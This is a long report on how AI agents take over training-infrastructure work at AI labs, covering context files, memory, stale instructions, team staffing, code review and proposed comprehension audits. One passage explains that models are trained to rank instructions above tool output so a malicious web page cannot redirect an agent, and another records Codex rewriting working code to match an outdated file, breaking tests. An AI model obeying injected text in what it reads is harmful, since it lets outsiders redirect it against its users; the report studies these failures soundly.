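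Running experiments and managing a cluster were rated as more automated than designing a model architecture, although they require a lot of knowledge about local machines and a new architecture can start from published ideas. One might expect the opposite order if missing system context were the main obstacle to automation. However, the ZGCM-1 team had given its agents much of the local knowledge. The team and its agents had developed a package of instructions and tools for the cluster, and the team fed records of meetings and past debugging into a shared system. In one case, the agents measured how data moved through the storage cluster and adapted the training software accordingly, which made training substantially faster. The ratings suggest that agents can do a lot of operational work once they have such context, and that design then remains limited by research judgement. They do not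 show how the same agents would have performed without that context.

Infrastructure work should not all be treated alike. As the middle of the table shows, contributors gave agents less autonomy in designing the training framework, the shared software on which every run depends, than in managing the platform it runs on. The project was also small by the standards of the leading labs, so its agents had less history to learn and fewer custom parts to understand. The contributors were assessing a way of working that their own paper promotes, though they did acknowledge its limits for evaluation work. When they built their test suite, they found that models left to improve it alone could repeat earlier assumptions, and people had to settle disagreements and approve important changes.

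Epoch AI uses a scale from 0 to 5 for the sixty-odd tasks on its list, but its numbers have different meanings. A rough match looks like this:

| Epoch AI's rating | Nearest ZGCM-1 level |
|---|---|
| 0: AI adds nothing | None |
| 1: occasionally convenient | 1 |
| 2: speeds up parts of a task that a person mostly does | 1 |
| 3: does large parts under close direction | 2 |
| 4: completes most of a task from a broad request, while a person supervises and approves | 3 |
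| 5: completes the task with little or no human involvement | 4 |
| None | 5: also sets the research goals |

A 4 for experimentation from the ZGCM-1 team is therefore a stronger claim than a 4 from Epoch AI would be. Anthropic's index of work led by Claude uses almost the same definition as Epoch AI's 4. The ZGCM-1 contributors rated work they had done themselves, while three authors at Epoch AI rated the work of frontier labs from outside and call the result quite subjective.

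Epoch AI's finer division of tasks is more useful for questions about staffing. The category "Experimentation and monitoring" covers launching a job, noticing an odd curve, diagnosing it and deciding what the result means. A single rating of 4 for all of these could hide a 5 for launching the job and a 2 for diagnosing the curve. Epoch AI's list is meant to keep such tasks separate, and it is especially detailed on tasks that need taste, because researchers disagree about them.

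### What researchers expected in 2024

The low ratings for design fit a forecast that researchers made before agents were in regular use. *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) asked eight researchers from companies, non-profits and universities how AI would change their work over the next five years. All eight expected engineering to drive the change. They said that forming hypotheses was essential but quick, while coding and debugging were just as essential and much slower. One had spent at least a month implementing variants of sparse attention.

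The participants disagreed about the pace of automation. Two expected agents to implement code and run experiments from a plain description within five years, and one of them thought a model might also manage the next training run. Two others expected little beyond better coding assistants. One participant considered a productivity gain of 20 to 50 per cent an extremely optimistic upper limit. A year later, Anthropic's staff believed they had gained 50 per cent on average.

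Owen also showed the participants two sample tasks: replacing the attention mechanism in a model and finding a timing bug in GPU code. Six of the eight said that agents that could do such tasks alone would automate a substantial part of their own work, but six also doubted that AI would be able to do them soon. Two years later, GPT-6 Astra solved most of the real bugs in OpenAI's debugging test.

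The forecast about the order of automation has held up so far. Agents took over much of the coding, debugging and monitoring before they took over the choice of research directions. But progress has been uneven across engineering tasks. At OpenAI in the autumn of 2026, agents still needed help far more often with inference and serving code than with monitoring runs.

The participants' list of obstacles has changed more. They named reliability, open-ended planning, long-context reasoning, deep reasoning and novelty, all of which are abilities of the model. None of them named the cold start, meaning the time it takes to explain a task to a model that lacks the background. The closest anyone came was one researcher's argument that a model could not necessarily use a whole repository just because it fit in the input. People had little reason to complain about the time spent explaining a task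 that the model could not yet do. Anthropic's engineers made that complaint a year later, when Claude could do enough of the work for explaining it to take up a noticeable share of the total time.

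## Trials of documents and memory that give agents system context

Most of the cold start that Anthropic's engineers complained about would disappear if a lab could write its explanations down once and give them to every agent. Companies and researchers tested several ways of giving agents this context in 2026. An agent can read a context file when it starts work, search the team's code and past incidents, or keep notes from one session to the next. A lab can also train the model further on its own data.

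### Meta's 59 context files

In April 2026, Meta reported a large trial of context files on one of its data pipelines, which had more than 4,100 files in four repositories and three programming languages. The pipeline does not train models, but like training infrastructure, it has custom code and interlocking settings. To add one data field, an engineer has to keep six subsystems consistent.

Meta already used AI to scan dashboards and compare faults with past incidents. But when it asked agents to change the pipeline's code, they often wrote code that compiled but was subtly wrong. For example, two configuration modes use different names for the same operation, and an agent that mixes them up gets wrong output without an error message. Dozens of values marked as deprecated must also stay, because removing them would break compatibility. A developer in METR's first trial described the same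 problem with a line of code that older data depended on.

Meta had agents build the documentation in a single session of more than 50 specialised tasks:

1. Two agents mapped the codebase.
2. Eleven analysts read every file and answered five questions about each module: what it configures, how people usually change it, which hidden patterns make builds fail, which other modules it depends on, and what informal knowledge the comments contain.
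3. Two writers turned the answers into context files.
4. Critics reviewed the files in three rounds, while other agents corrected mistakes and covered missing directories.
5. Testers tried more than 55 queries from the point of view of five kinds of user.

Each of the 59 files has 25 to 35 lines and gives commands to copy, the three to five most important source files, hidden patterns, and links to related files. The analysts found more than 50 undocumented patterns. In one, a pipeline stage gives a field a temporary name that a later stage changes, and using the wrong name makes the code generator fail silently. According to Meta, all 59 files together fill less than 0.1 per cent of a modern model's context window, the text it can take in at once. At about 1,000 tokens each, they would fill nearly 6 per cent of a million-token window, so Meta's figure probably refers to a single file.

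On six tasks, agents with the files used roughly 40 per cent fewer tool calls and tokens. Getting guidance on complex workflows took about 30 minutes, down from about two days of research and talking to engineers. Meta measured this itself and calls the test preliminary. It does not report how often the agents' changes were correct, with or without the files, although subtle errors were the original problem. With only six tasks, one unusual case could shift the average considerably. The two days may include time spent waiting for colleagues to reply, and Meta doesn't say how many cases that comparison covers.

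The analysts worked by reading files, so the patterns they found must have been at least implicit in the code or its comments, although Meta describes the patterns as knowledge that had existed only in engineers' heads. Collecting these scattered facts without taking up any veteran's time was a considerable achievement, but the analysts could not have recovered decisions that had left no trace in the files.

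### Controlled studies of context files

Most projects put such instructions in a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agent loads at the start of each session. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, ran four combinations of agent and model on the same tasks with no file, with an AI-generated file, and with the developers' own file where one existed. The tasks included 300 from 11 popular Python projects and 138 from 12 little-known ones. Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, measured how long Codex took to make 124 small changes. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, compared no file, the full file in every prompt, and wiki pages that the agent could open as needed.

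| Study | Models | Effect on success | Effect on effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gloaguen and colleagues, generated files | Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two smaller models | 0.5% lower on popular projects, 2% lower on little-known ones | Cost 20% and 23% higher |
| Gloaguen and colleagues, developers' files | The same | 2.4% higher | Cost up to 19% higher |
| Lulla and colleagues | GPT-5.2-Codex | Not fully evaluated | Median time 29% lower, output tokens 17% lower |
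| Khatri | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 | No detectable change | Little change overall |

None of these changes in success is statistically significant. However, Gloaguen and colleagues found that developers' files worked significantly better than generated ones, which raises some doubt about Meta's files, since agents wrote them.

Meta's report objects that academic research of this kind tested projects such as Django, which models already know from their training data. That objection applies to the 300 tasks from popular projects but not to the 138 from little-known ones, where generated files did no better. Still, a small public Python library may follow conventions that a model can guess, while Meta's pipeline has rules that exist nowhere else. An AI lab's training code is probably more like Meta's pipeline in this respect.

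The studies disagree about effort partly because of what they counted. Lulla and colleagues found that agents with a context file finished faster and wrote less text, but the median total of text read and written hardly changed. They also limited the tasks to at most 100 changed lines and chose projects whose context files described both structure and conventions. Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents with a context file searched more and ran more tests. This costs more, but a maintainer might want the extra testing.

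Khatri also examined the failures that came closest to passing and concluded that the agents had lacked skill, not facts about the project. In one task, an agent had to refresh a login token before it expired but wrote code that retried after a failure. Meta's pipeline agents, by contrast, failed because they did not know which of two names a private system expected, which they could not have worked out through skill alone. Khatri's experiment had only 17 tasks and would have missed even a 30-point improvement nearly half the time. The files were also general guides, so the result does not show whether it would help to give an agent the one fact that a task depended on.

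### What the useful files contain

Agents do follow instructions in these files. Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents used uv, a package manager, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. Overviews of the codebase were much less useful, because they did not help agents reach the relevant source files any sooner. Developers often write them anyway, and *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites a study that found sections on architecture in 72.6 per cent of 328 files for Claude Code.

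An agent can list the directories itself, so a file should contain what the agent can't easily find out. *AfterVibe* (2026) makes the same argument about written specifications, whose useful part is mostly the project's own decisions. For example, the file in one of Khatri's projects included a warning that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. Claude ran the full set an average of 3.67 times per attempt without the file, 2.44 times with it, and 1.67 times with the wiki pages. Khatri found this in a later analysis of a few tasks, so it is only suggestive, but a research engineer would notice that kind of saving.

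Meta credits its success to keeping files short, loading them only when relevant, and reviewing them repeatedly. The controlled studies give little support to the first two. Gloaguen and colleagues found no significant effect of length, and Khatri's agents were not correct more often when they could choose what to read. The hidden patterns are a more likely explanation for Meta's success, though Meta did not test the parts of its method separately.

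A team can discover which facts are missing from its guidance by letting agents make mistakes. *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) reports on guidance that researchers refined through trial bug fixes. With the refined guidance, an agent consistently solved 31 tasks that it did not consistently solve with unrefined guidance or none. These tasks were easier than average, and in about a third of them the main difficulty was finding where to make a small addition.

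*PRAXIS* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turned such practice into a procedure. The system deletes the body of an existing function and has an agent rewrite it from a description. It runs the old and new versions on the same inputs and shows the agent every difference in the output, for up to three rounds. The agent then writes down each rule it had missed, with the evidence for it and when it applies. The system shows the rule to any agent that later opens or edits related code. In one project, for example, a function that sets up a document search must also register its language model with a shared router, or other parts of the program silently use a default model.

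An agent running DeepSeek-V3.2 passed 19.1 per cent of a benchmark's 131 tasks (25 tasks) without rules drawn from practice and 32.1 per cent (42 tasks) with them. With rules drawn from reading the code instead, it passed 27.5 per cent (36 tasks), so reading alone could account for 11 of the 17 extra passes. GPT-5.5 improved much more, from 16.0 to 42.8 per cent, while Qwen3.6-Plus improved by less than two points. The rules are undocumented knowledge, since an agent can write them down, although Jiang and colleagues call them tacit. A lab could use the method on its training code, as long as a function's problems show up in a small test. Practice on one chip would not reveal a rule that matters only when thousands of chips communicate.

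### Searching code and past incidents

Context files have to be short, so most of a team's records will not fit in them. To use the rest, an agent has to realise that it lacks something, search for it in the right words, and judge whether the result applies to the case at hand. Agents often fail at the first step. In one failure that Jiang and colleagues analysed in detail, the agent never looked for the missing rules and gave no sign of suspecting that they existed. When Jiang and colleagues replaced automatic delivery of the rules with an ordinary similarity search, the pass rate fell from 32.1 to 28.2 per cent.

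In the invented case of the loss that jumps, an agent that searched the chat threads for similar jumps might find nothing. Searching for the hot node's number would bring up its two earlier failures, but the agent would first have to think of checking the node. A lab could avoid this problem by attaching each node's history to its alerts, much as Jiang and colleagues attach rules to functions.

Meta built two search tools for its pipeline. With the first, a dependency index, an agent can find out what a change would affect using about 200 tokens, compared with about 6,000 if it explored the files. For questions about the pipeline's health, the second tool scans dashboards and compares them with more than 85 patterns from past incidents. Meta doesn't report how often this tool finds the right pattern. An incident archive is least likely to contain a precedent for the rarest faults.

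Developers interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) reported that much of the knowledge their agents needed, such as the reasons for a design, had never been written down, so search could not find it. One said he could ask a colleague why the code was written that way, whereas the model "has no way to ask". Some teams therefore set their agents to pause when such knowledge was missing, so a developer could find the person who had it. GPT-6 Astra can send a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer.

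The *ZGCM-1* team put an agent into its regular meeting channels. The agent records and summarizes each discussion, then passes tasks to other agents. Reasons that people mention aloud can then become searchable without anyone writing a document. The team says the agent reduces the work of turning meetings into engineering tasks, but gives no comparison with and without it.

### Notes and memory

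An agent's context window fills up during a long investigation. The usual remedy is compaction, in which the model summarises the session so far and continues from the summary. Each round can lose details, such as why an attempted fix failed. OpenAI's launch announcement *GPT-6 Astra* describes an alternative in Codex. The agent keeps notes that remain available when a new context window begins, and it can search the earlier windows for requirements or test results that it left out of the notes.

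This should suit research debugging, where an engineer may need to know on the third day exactly what a test showed on the first. OpenAI introduced the feature as an experimental setting, planned to make it the default within weeks, and published no measurement of its effect. OpenAI also presents it as a way to handle long sessions, not as a way to pass knowledge to other agents.

In *No Reset*, Froger, Bettini and colleagues at Meta (2026) gave models up to 40 tasks in one session and compared the results with fresh starts on the same tasks. With the accumulated history, all three models wrote 20 to 60 per cent fewer output tokens. On coding tasks, they inspected fewer files in the repository because the session already contained information about it. But the history did not raise their average success rates. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 succeeded about as often as they did from a fresh start,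 while DeepSeek v4 Pro's success rate fell by 5.9 percentage points.

Agents also carried mistakes forward. One wrote a script that fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130, then reused it in later tasks without checking whether there were more contacts. Agents whose scripts had a fixed limit like this succeeded in 77.2 per cent of cases, compared with 86.7 per cent for agents whose scripts checked that they had retrieved everything. When Froger and colleagues gave models more memory on coding tasks, by enlarging the context window from 200,000 tokens to a million, all three models did worse than from a fresh start, by 4.3 to 15.1 points.

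A separate memory system can select what to keep. *VibeMemBench* (2026) warns that an agent may recall a fact without the fact helping it repair code, so the useful comparison is between finished repairs with and without memory. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MemDev-Bench*, made that comparison on 133 tasks that Claude Code, running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, had usually failed. On new attempts, the agent solved 35.3 per cent without memory and 41.6 per cent with a memory system called A-Mem and a long history of the same project. The net gain of 6.3 points reflects 13.2 points of new successes minus 6.9 points of new failures. Most failures came from reusing an old solution without checking that it fitted the new problem.

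Chen and colleagues also gave the agent its raw records of earlier work, without any summary. It then needed about 113 steps per task instead of 185, apparently because summaries tend to leave out how the earlier work proceeded. The agent used about 33 million input tokens per task, five times as many as with A-Mem. A lab would probably accept that token use during an incident that has stopped thousands of chips.

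### Training on a lab's own data

A lab can also continue a model's training on its code, documents and incident reports, or reward the model for completing internal tasks. Training changes the model's parameters, so the agent can use what it learned without first realizing that it might be missing something and looking it up, as it must with written records. Jiang and colleagues mention two drawbacks, the high cost of preparing labelled examples and the risk that new training damages abilities the model already has. Engineers also can't correct a single outdated fact in the parameters the way they can edit a line in a file.

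Facts that change slowly, such as how to program a lab's own chips, look like the best candidates for training into the model. The condition of a particular node can change overnight, so it belongs in a record that the agent checks when needed.

Training can also teach an agent to handle records better. Froger and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on sequences of assistant tasks within one long session, and rewarded each task partly for its effect on later ones. They then tested it on coding, which the training had not included. Its success rate was 6.0 points lower in a long session than from a fresh start. The drop was 21.9 points for a model trained on the same kind of tasks one at a time. The model trained on long sessions also ran tests more than twice as often. A lab could train an agent in this habit of checking once, then apply the habit to records that change every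 day.

### Which knowledge each method reaches

System context can be in the code, in other records, in people's heads, or in a running system that nobody has yet examined.

| Where the knowledge is | Context files | Search | Notes and memory | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, settings and change history | Yes, for the patterns someone has picked out | Yes, if the agent knows what to look for | Yes, for parts it has worked on | Yes, as they stood at the time of training |
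| Logs, tickets, chat and documents | Only what someone copies into the file | Yes, with access | Only what the agent has already read | Only if they are in the training data |
| People's heads | Undocumented knowledge, once someone writes it down | No | Corrections that people give the agent | Indirectly, from many examples of their decisions |
| Unexamined behaviour of the system | No | No | Yes, after the agent has run a test | No |

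Tacit knowledge is the hardest to supply by any of these methods, because a lab may have few examples of each kind of fault for a model to learn from. A model doesn't need such training to use undocumented knowledge, since a veteran can write it in a file or correct an agent once and have it take a note.

### When records go out of date

Records of a system can go out of date. Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, cite a check of 356 repositories, 23.0 per cent of which had possibly outdated references in their instruction files. They took three outdated lines from active projects and had two Claude models fix bugs with each line left unchanged, corrected or removed. Over 732 runs, the models fixed nearly every bug in all three conditions.

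The outdated instructions did harm by creating extra work. In one project, the instruction file gave a test command for a folder that had since moved. Claude Sonnet 5.5 needed 7.8 tool calls per task with this line and 5.8 with the corrected one. In 19 of 40 runs, its first check of its own repair ran no tests, although the terminal reported success. Deleting the line did not reduce tool calls, because Sonnet then had to work out how to run the tests. No agent corrected an instruction file in any run, so the next agent would have had the same problem.

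An agent can follow an outdated convention without any sign of trouble, whereas a wrong file path soon produces an error. For *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small projects in which the instruction file prescribed one convention and the code used another. Agents followed the file in 90.1 per cent of their choices. Claude Code reported the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still usually followed the file. Codex rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

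Xu and Wu attribute this to a security measure. Developers train models to rank instructions above text that a tool returns, so that a malicious web page can't redirect an agent. The model receives the context file as an instruction and the code as a tool's output. Adding one sentence that gave existing code precedence over documentation raised the share of choices that matched the code from 4.2 to 91.4 per cent. This improvement is easy to make, but if somebody has broken a rule in the code by mistake, an agent with that instruction may copy the mistake.

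Teams can also try to catch outdated records before an agent reads them. Meta's automated jobs check file paths, look for gaps, repeat the reviews and repair outdated references every few weeks. With a three-week cycle, a line that became wrong at a random moment would stay wrong for about ten days on average. That may be acceptable for a settled pipeline, but engineers can change a training system several times in that period. *Codified Context* (2026) describes a faster check, a script that warns the agent at the start of a session if source files have changed but the matching document has not. In the project where the script was added, outdated documents had already led agents to write conflicting code at least twice.

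Such a script needs a record of which code each statement depends on. *Executable Code Knowledge* (2026) points out that ordinary rules and memories seldom include this link. Checking file paths would also miss some outdated rules. For example, ByteDance's practice of acting on the second network alert within five minutes could become wrong after a hardware upgrade, even if no file moved.

Records can even go out of date while an agent is working. In an experiment from *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026), an agent read that a shop offered free shipping on orders of at least 100. The researchers then lowered the threshold to 50, but the agent still answered that an order of 60 did not qualify. An agent that monitors a training run for days should therefore reread a setting before acting on it.

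Rereading the code is not always enough either. In the Marin team's case of the cached test questions, an agent could have found the error only by inspecting the data the cluster was actually using.

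## Staffing and organisation of model-training teams

People have to write the records that agents rely on, correct them when a system changes, and check the work agents do with them. The labs have published far less about these people than about the agents. OpenAI's figures, for example, do not separate infrastructure engineers from other researchers, so they cannot show whether the company now employs more or fewer of these engineers. Most claims about how large a training team should be are therefore inferred from changes in the work.

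### Team sizes and hiring

Most direct accounts of staffing concern product teams. According to Engineering Leadership's *How Companies Build AI-Native Engineering Teams*, which draws on a conversation with the head of ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's teams mostly have two to four engineers, and the company mostly hires software engineers who can take a project from idea through launch to maintenance. Ojstersek (2026), who spoke to ChatGPT's head of engineering, also describes overlapping roles and engineers who often own a problem from start to finish. Such teams can be small partly because other people run their products' servers. A model-training team is itself responsible for the machines, the network and the shared code, and someone has to be reachable at night.

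Evidence about training staff is more indirect. Anthropic has advertised for pretraining engineers, but the advertisements don't show how many it hired or how experienced they were. Chan and colleagues suggest that outside organisations could estimate the number of researchers at each lab from public sources. To learn about training teams, these organisations would also have to count infrastructure roles separately.

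The best record of how a workforce changed comes from a software company, not an AI lab. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague normally reviews before merging it into the shared version.

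By April 2026, developers were submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests each as in early 2025. The total was 3.1 times as high, so about one and a half times as many people must have been submitting changes. Some may have been managers who had gone back to writing code, so the increase is not a count of new hires. Still, the company did not use the higher output to get by with fewer developers.

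He and colleagues attribute about a 1.46-fold gain to the developers' own use of AI. The rest of the increase reached everyone at once in early 2026, and the data do not show how much of it AI caused. Starting to use AI raised output by 27 per cent for engineers below senior level, 42 per cent for senior engineers and 39 per cent for staff engineers, who rank above them. The differences between levels were not statistically significant, so the study provides little evidence that agents mainly help senior people.

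The age of the code made a clearer difference. Output rose by 44 per cent in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12 per cent in older ones, too little to distinguish from no change. Older code may require more knowledge of the system, but it also used older technology, which could explain the gap instead. If system knowledge is the reason, agents will probably raise output less in a lab's long-lived training code than in its new experiments.

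### How few people could retrain GPT-4

In OpenAI's 2025 video about GPT-4.5, Altman asked how small a team could retrain GPT-4 from scratch with everything the company had learned since. Alex Paino, who had worked on GPT-4.5's pretraining, thought it would probably take five to ten people. Altman had mentioned an effort by "hundreds of people", which referred to GPT-4.5 according to Deciphr AI's notes but to GPT-4 according to Business Insider. Paino's estimate is far smaller in either case, but it depends on several assumptions.

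The small team would inherit software that a much larger group had built and debugged, and would know which training recipe works and how good the result should be. It would also use hardware that OpenAI already understood. According to Deciphr AI, the GPT-4.5 team found that failure rates are high when a generation of hardware is new and drop considerably later. The five to ten people presumably do not include everyone who runs the data centre or maintains the shared code.

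In early 2025, the saving came from experience and from knowledge that engineers had already turned into software, as ByteDance did when it automated recovery from failures. Agents might reduce the number further, but the estimate is not evidence that they would, because nobody on the panel was estimating what agents could do.

The next model needs new work, however. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said in a passage Lockwood transcribed that the team could not have trained GPT-4.5 on exactly the same software and machines as GPT-4. The run needed more computing power than a single cluster had, so the team had to spread the run over several clusters and change how it managed the run's state. Even so, the result was "at the edge of what we could keep up with". He wanted better fault tolerance before another tenfold increase in scale, so that the team would not have to worry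 about keeping such a run going.

Planning had also begun about a year before the run started. A lab that only repeated its last run could probably manage with very few people. The number needed for a new run depends on how much the lab changes from the last one, and frontier labs change a lot.

### Fewer engineers, more engineers or new ones

Some people expect labs to move towards small teams of senior engineers. Agents now write scripts, trace ordinary errors and answer questions about the codebase, work that used to suit new engineers. The remaining tasks require more judgement and knowledge of the system. Small teams also spend less time on coordination, since five people form ten pairs who may need to talk, while ten people form 45.

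However, a training run continues for all 168 hours of the week. Ten people who share on-call duty equally each take about five weeks of it a year, whereas four people take 13 weeks each. A small team is also more exposed to departures. If each engineer has a 15 per cent chance of leaving within a year and only one understands a system, there is a 15 per cent chance that nobody will understand it a year later. If two engineers understand it and decide independently whether to leave, the chance falls to about 2 per cent, but the real risk is higher because a rival may hire both together. Chan and colleagues also warn that a radical cut in the number of researchers could leave decisions about dangerous capabilities to a handful of people.

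The opposite prediction is that labs will want more engineers because each one has become more valuable. Suppose an engineer costs 100 units a week and three successive hires would add 130, 110 and 90 units of value, each adding less than the last because the lab does the most useful work first. The lab should hire two. If agents double what each person can do, the third would add 180, and the lab should hire that person too, as long as that person's agents cost less than 80.

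This argument holds only if the extra work is useful and nothing else limits it. At the software company, He and colleagues found that the extra pull requests were larger than before and included a higher proportion of new features and bug fixes, so developers were probably not just splitting up their work to reach the target. But the study could not measure how much the extra code accomplished. Spending on Claude Code per pull request also rose more than tenfold between July 2025 and April 2026, so the cost of agents can grow much faster than output.

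In model training, extra code is useful if it leads to an improvement that gets into a core training run. Before that can happen, a lab needs chips to test the change and people who can judge the results. If it is short of either, another engineer with a dozen agents may only add to the changes waiting to be tested or judged. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up a larger share of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks. If so, a lab should hire people who can do those tasks or learn to do them.

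The argument for hiring junior engineers is that today's experts learned by doing the work that agents are taking over. It applies differently to general skill and to knowledge of a lab's own systems. A lab can get general skill by hiring experienced engineers from competitors, so each lab has an incentive to let others pay for the training. If they all do this, there will be fewer experienced engineers for any of them to hire. But even an engineer with ten years at another company has to learn a lab's own systems after joining.

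Every lab therefore needs people who are learning its systems, although they don't have to be juniors. For training infrastructure, this need seems a stronger reason to hire than the general rise in output per engineer. It is also a reason not to cut a team to the number of people who can handle a normal week. No published comparison of training teams has tested this argument. The argument is also weaker if agents learn systems well enough to teach newcomers, or if labs replace their systems so often that long experience is no longer useful.

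### Learning a system when agents do the debugging

Newcomers used to learn partly by asking colleagues. In Anthropic's interviews from August 2025, one employee said 80 to 90 per cent of their questions now went to Claude, though they asked many more questions than before. A senior engineer was sad that junior people came with questions less often, but thought they got better answers and learned faster. About half the interviewees reported no change in how their teams worked together.

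Other employees worried about losing unplanned learning. An engineer working on a hard bug reads code and documentation that turn out to be unrelated, and gradually learns how the whole system works. One employee said there was "a lot less of that going on" because Claude could go straight to the problem. Another used to explore every setting of a new tool and could recall the details in conversation, but now had to ask AI about new tools.

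Anthropic describes a "paradox of supervision", in which people need coding skills to supervise Claude but may lose those skills by relying on it. Staff disagreed about how serious this was. One engineer admitted to losing skills but said the skills could come back if needed. Others did some tasks without Claude to stay in practice. A senior engineer who had learned to program before such tools existed thought that someone early in their career would need a lot of deliberate effort to keep improving.

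These impressions have some experimental support. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin on developers learning a new programming library. Using AI weakened the developers' understanding of the concepts and their ability to read and debug code, and on average it did not save them significant time.

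The experiments concern general skill, since any developer can study a programming library. It is reasonable to infer that engineers would also learn less about a lab's own cluster when agents do the debugging, because a private cluster has no textbook and engineers have few chances to learn about it outside work. But a newcomer can ask an agent to explain unfamiliar code at any hour, which may make up for part of the loss.

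A lab could preserve some of the learning that newcomers lose when agents solve problems for them by choosing some problems for them to solve themselves. For example, a new engineer could spend two hours a week diagnosing a past incident from its original logs, without an agent, and then go through the actual cause with someone who was there. A wrong diagnosis would do no harm, so the exercise could use a fault that had once stopped thousands of chips.

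### Reviewing more code with the same people

Code review has traditionally been one of the main ways for engineers to learn what their colleagues are changing. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of reviewers grew about 1.5 times while the number of pull requests tripled, so the number per reviewer doubled. The company kept up mostly by using automated reviewers.

| Share of pull requests with | Before the target | By the end of the study |
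|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated review | about 19% | about 84% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The proportion of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results are good evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They would not reveal a slow loss of understanding, which might do no visible harm until a fault appeared that only someone familiar with the code could diagnose.

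AI developers' open-source projects show a similar pattern. Bodkin and colleagues compared projects from 224 organisations in early 2024 and in the period up to June 2026. Their main comparison excluded accounts that submit changes in bulk. By the end, the number of reviewer comments per thousand lines had fallen to 46 per cent of the early 2024 level on changes with no sign of AI use, and to 36 per cent on changes with such signs. Over the same period, the median regular contributor's volume of code rose by 183 per cent.

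Multiplying these figures suggests that contributors received about as many comments in total as before, or slightly more, on almost three times as much code. The calculation is rough because the figures come from different samples, but it fits He and colleagues' finding that the median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. People's capacity for careful review seems to have stayed about the same.

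Some staff at the leading labs describe a larger change. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote in 2026 that "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". An Anthropic employee said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". These are individual remarks, and people uneasy about a trend may be more likely to write about it. Anthropic has warned that human review will become the bottleneck if people cannot keep up with the code Claude writes.

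Bodkin and colleagues propose that auditors test whether people still understand the work they approve. The auditors would choose a piece of work, such as a change to a training recipe, and spend up to about 90 minutes questioning the people responsible for it. Those people could use AI to find and display their work, but not to answer the questions. If they failed, the lab would have to stop developing it and pause any release that depended on it until they could show they understood the work.

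Auditors would not have to examine everything. If a share f of all work would fail, and auditors pick n pieces at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>.

A 99 per cent chance requires 17 audits if f is 25 per cent and 90 if f is 5 per cent. Nobody has yet tried such audits at a lab, but Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the lab's.

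A group would pass the audit if at least one member could answer each important question. This is a sensible way to judge whether people understand a change, but it would not detect dependence on a single expert. To check for that, auditors could easily also ask who else in the room could have given the same answer.

### Ownership, on-call duty and records

OpenAI's *Building an AI-native engineering team*, a general guide for software teams at other companies, divides work into what engineers delegate to agents, what they review and what they still own. Three of its categories also matter for training infrastructure.

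| Work | Agents do | Engineers check | Engineers own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | The first version of a well-specified feature | Design, speed, security and the risks of switching over | New abstractions and changes that affect many systems |
| Code review | The first pass | Fit with the architecture and conventions | The final review and the decision to merge |
| Documentation | Summaries of files and changes, lists of dependencies | Runbooks (written procedures for incidents) and overviews of core services | Structure, standards and anything critical to safety |

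The guide tells engineers to read each change and understand its implications before merging it. It dates from a time when leading models could complete half of tasks about two hours long, and Selsam's remark suggests that practice at OpenAI has since moved away from this advice. Requiring people to understand every change has little effect if they don't have time to do so. A lab might do better to list the parts of its code where the rule always applies, such as the code that saves checkpoints, and accept lighter review of scripts for a single experiment.

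Shared systems also need named owners. Metacast's *How OpenAI's engineering org is reshaping teams, roles and workflows*, an outline of a podcast interview, mentions OpenAI's use of a "directly responsible individual", one person who answers for a piece of work. This prevents problems from being neglected because neither of two teams is responsible for them. But if the owner is the only person who understands the system, this arrangement makes the team more dependent on that person. Each important system therefore needs a deputy who keeps their knowledge of it current by regularly making changes to it.

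On-call duty is a more practical test of ownership, since the owner gets the call when something breaks. Engineering Leadership reports that the team maintaining Codex's backend is on call. If agents resolve most alerts, engineers will get fewer calls, but those calls will be about problems the agents couldn't solve. Engineers would then face the hardest faults with less recent practice on easy ones. Lisanne Bainbridge described this difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* in 1983. Teams can limit it by having engineers handle some routine incidents themselves, although this gives up part of the time that agents save.

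Plans go out of date faster too. In Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org*, a member of the Claude Code team recalls that Claude Code made a six-month roadmap obsolete by the third month. The team now plans work shortly before starting it. That suits a product whose parts can change separately, but teams that run large clusters have less freedom to plan this way because they have to order hardware and test a run long before it starts.

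Someone also needs to be responsible for keeping records up to date. OpenAI's guide says that individuals often hold critical knowledge that nobody has written down, and that documentation projects are usually one-off efforts whose results go out of date as the system changes. It recommends having agents update descriptions whenever they change the code, while engineers add the reasons for decisions. This division is sensible because an agent can see what changed but may not know why. Agents could maintain most of the text in context files like Meta's, but someone who knows the system would have to check it for omissions.

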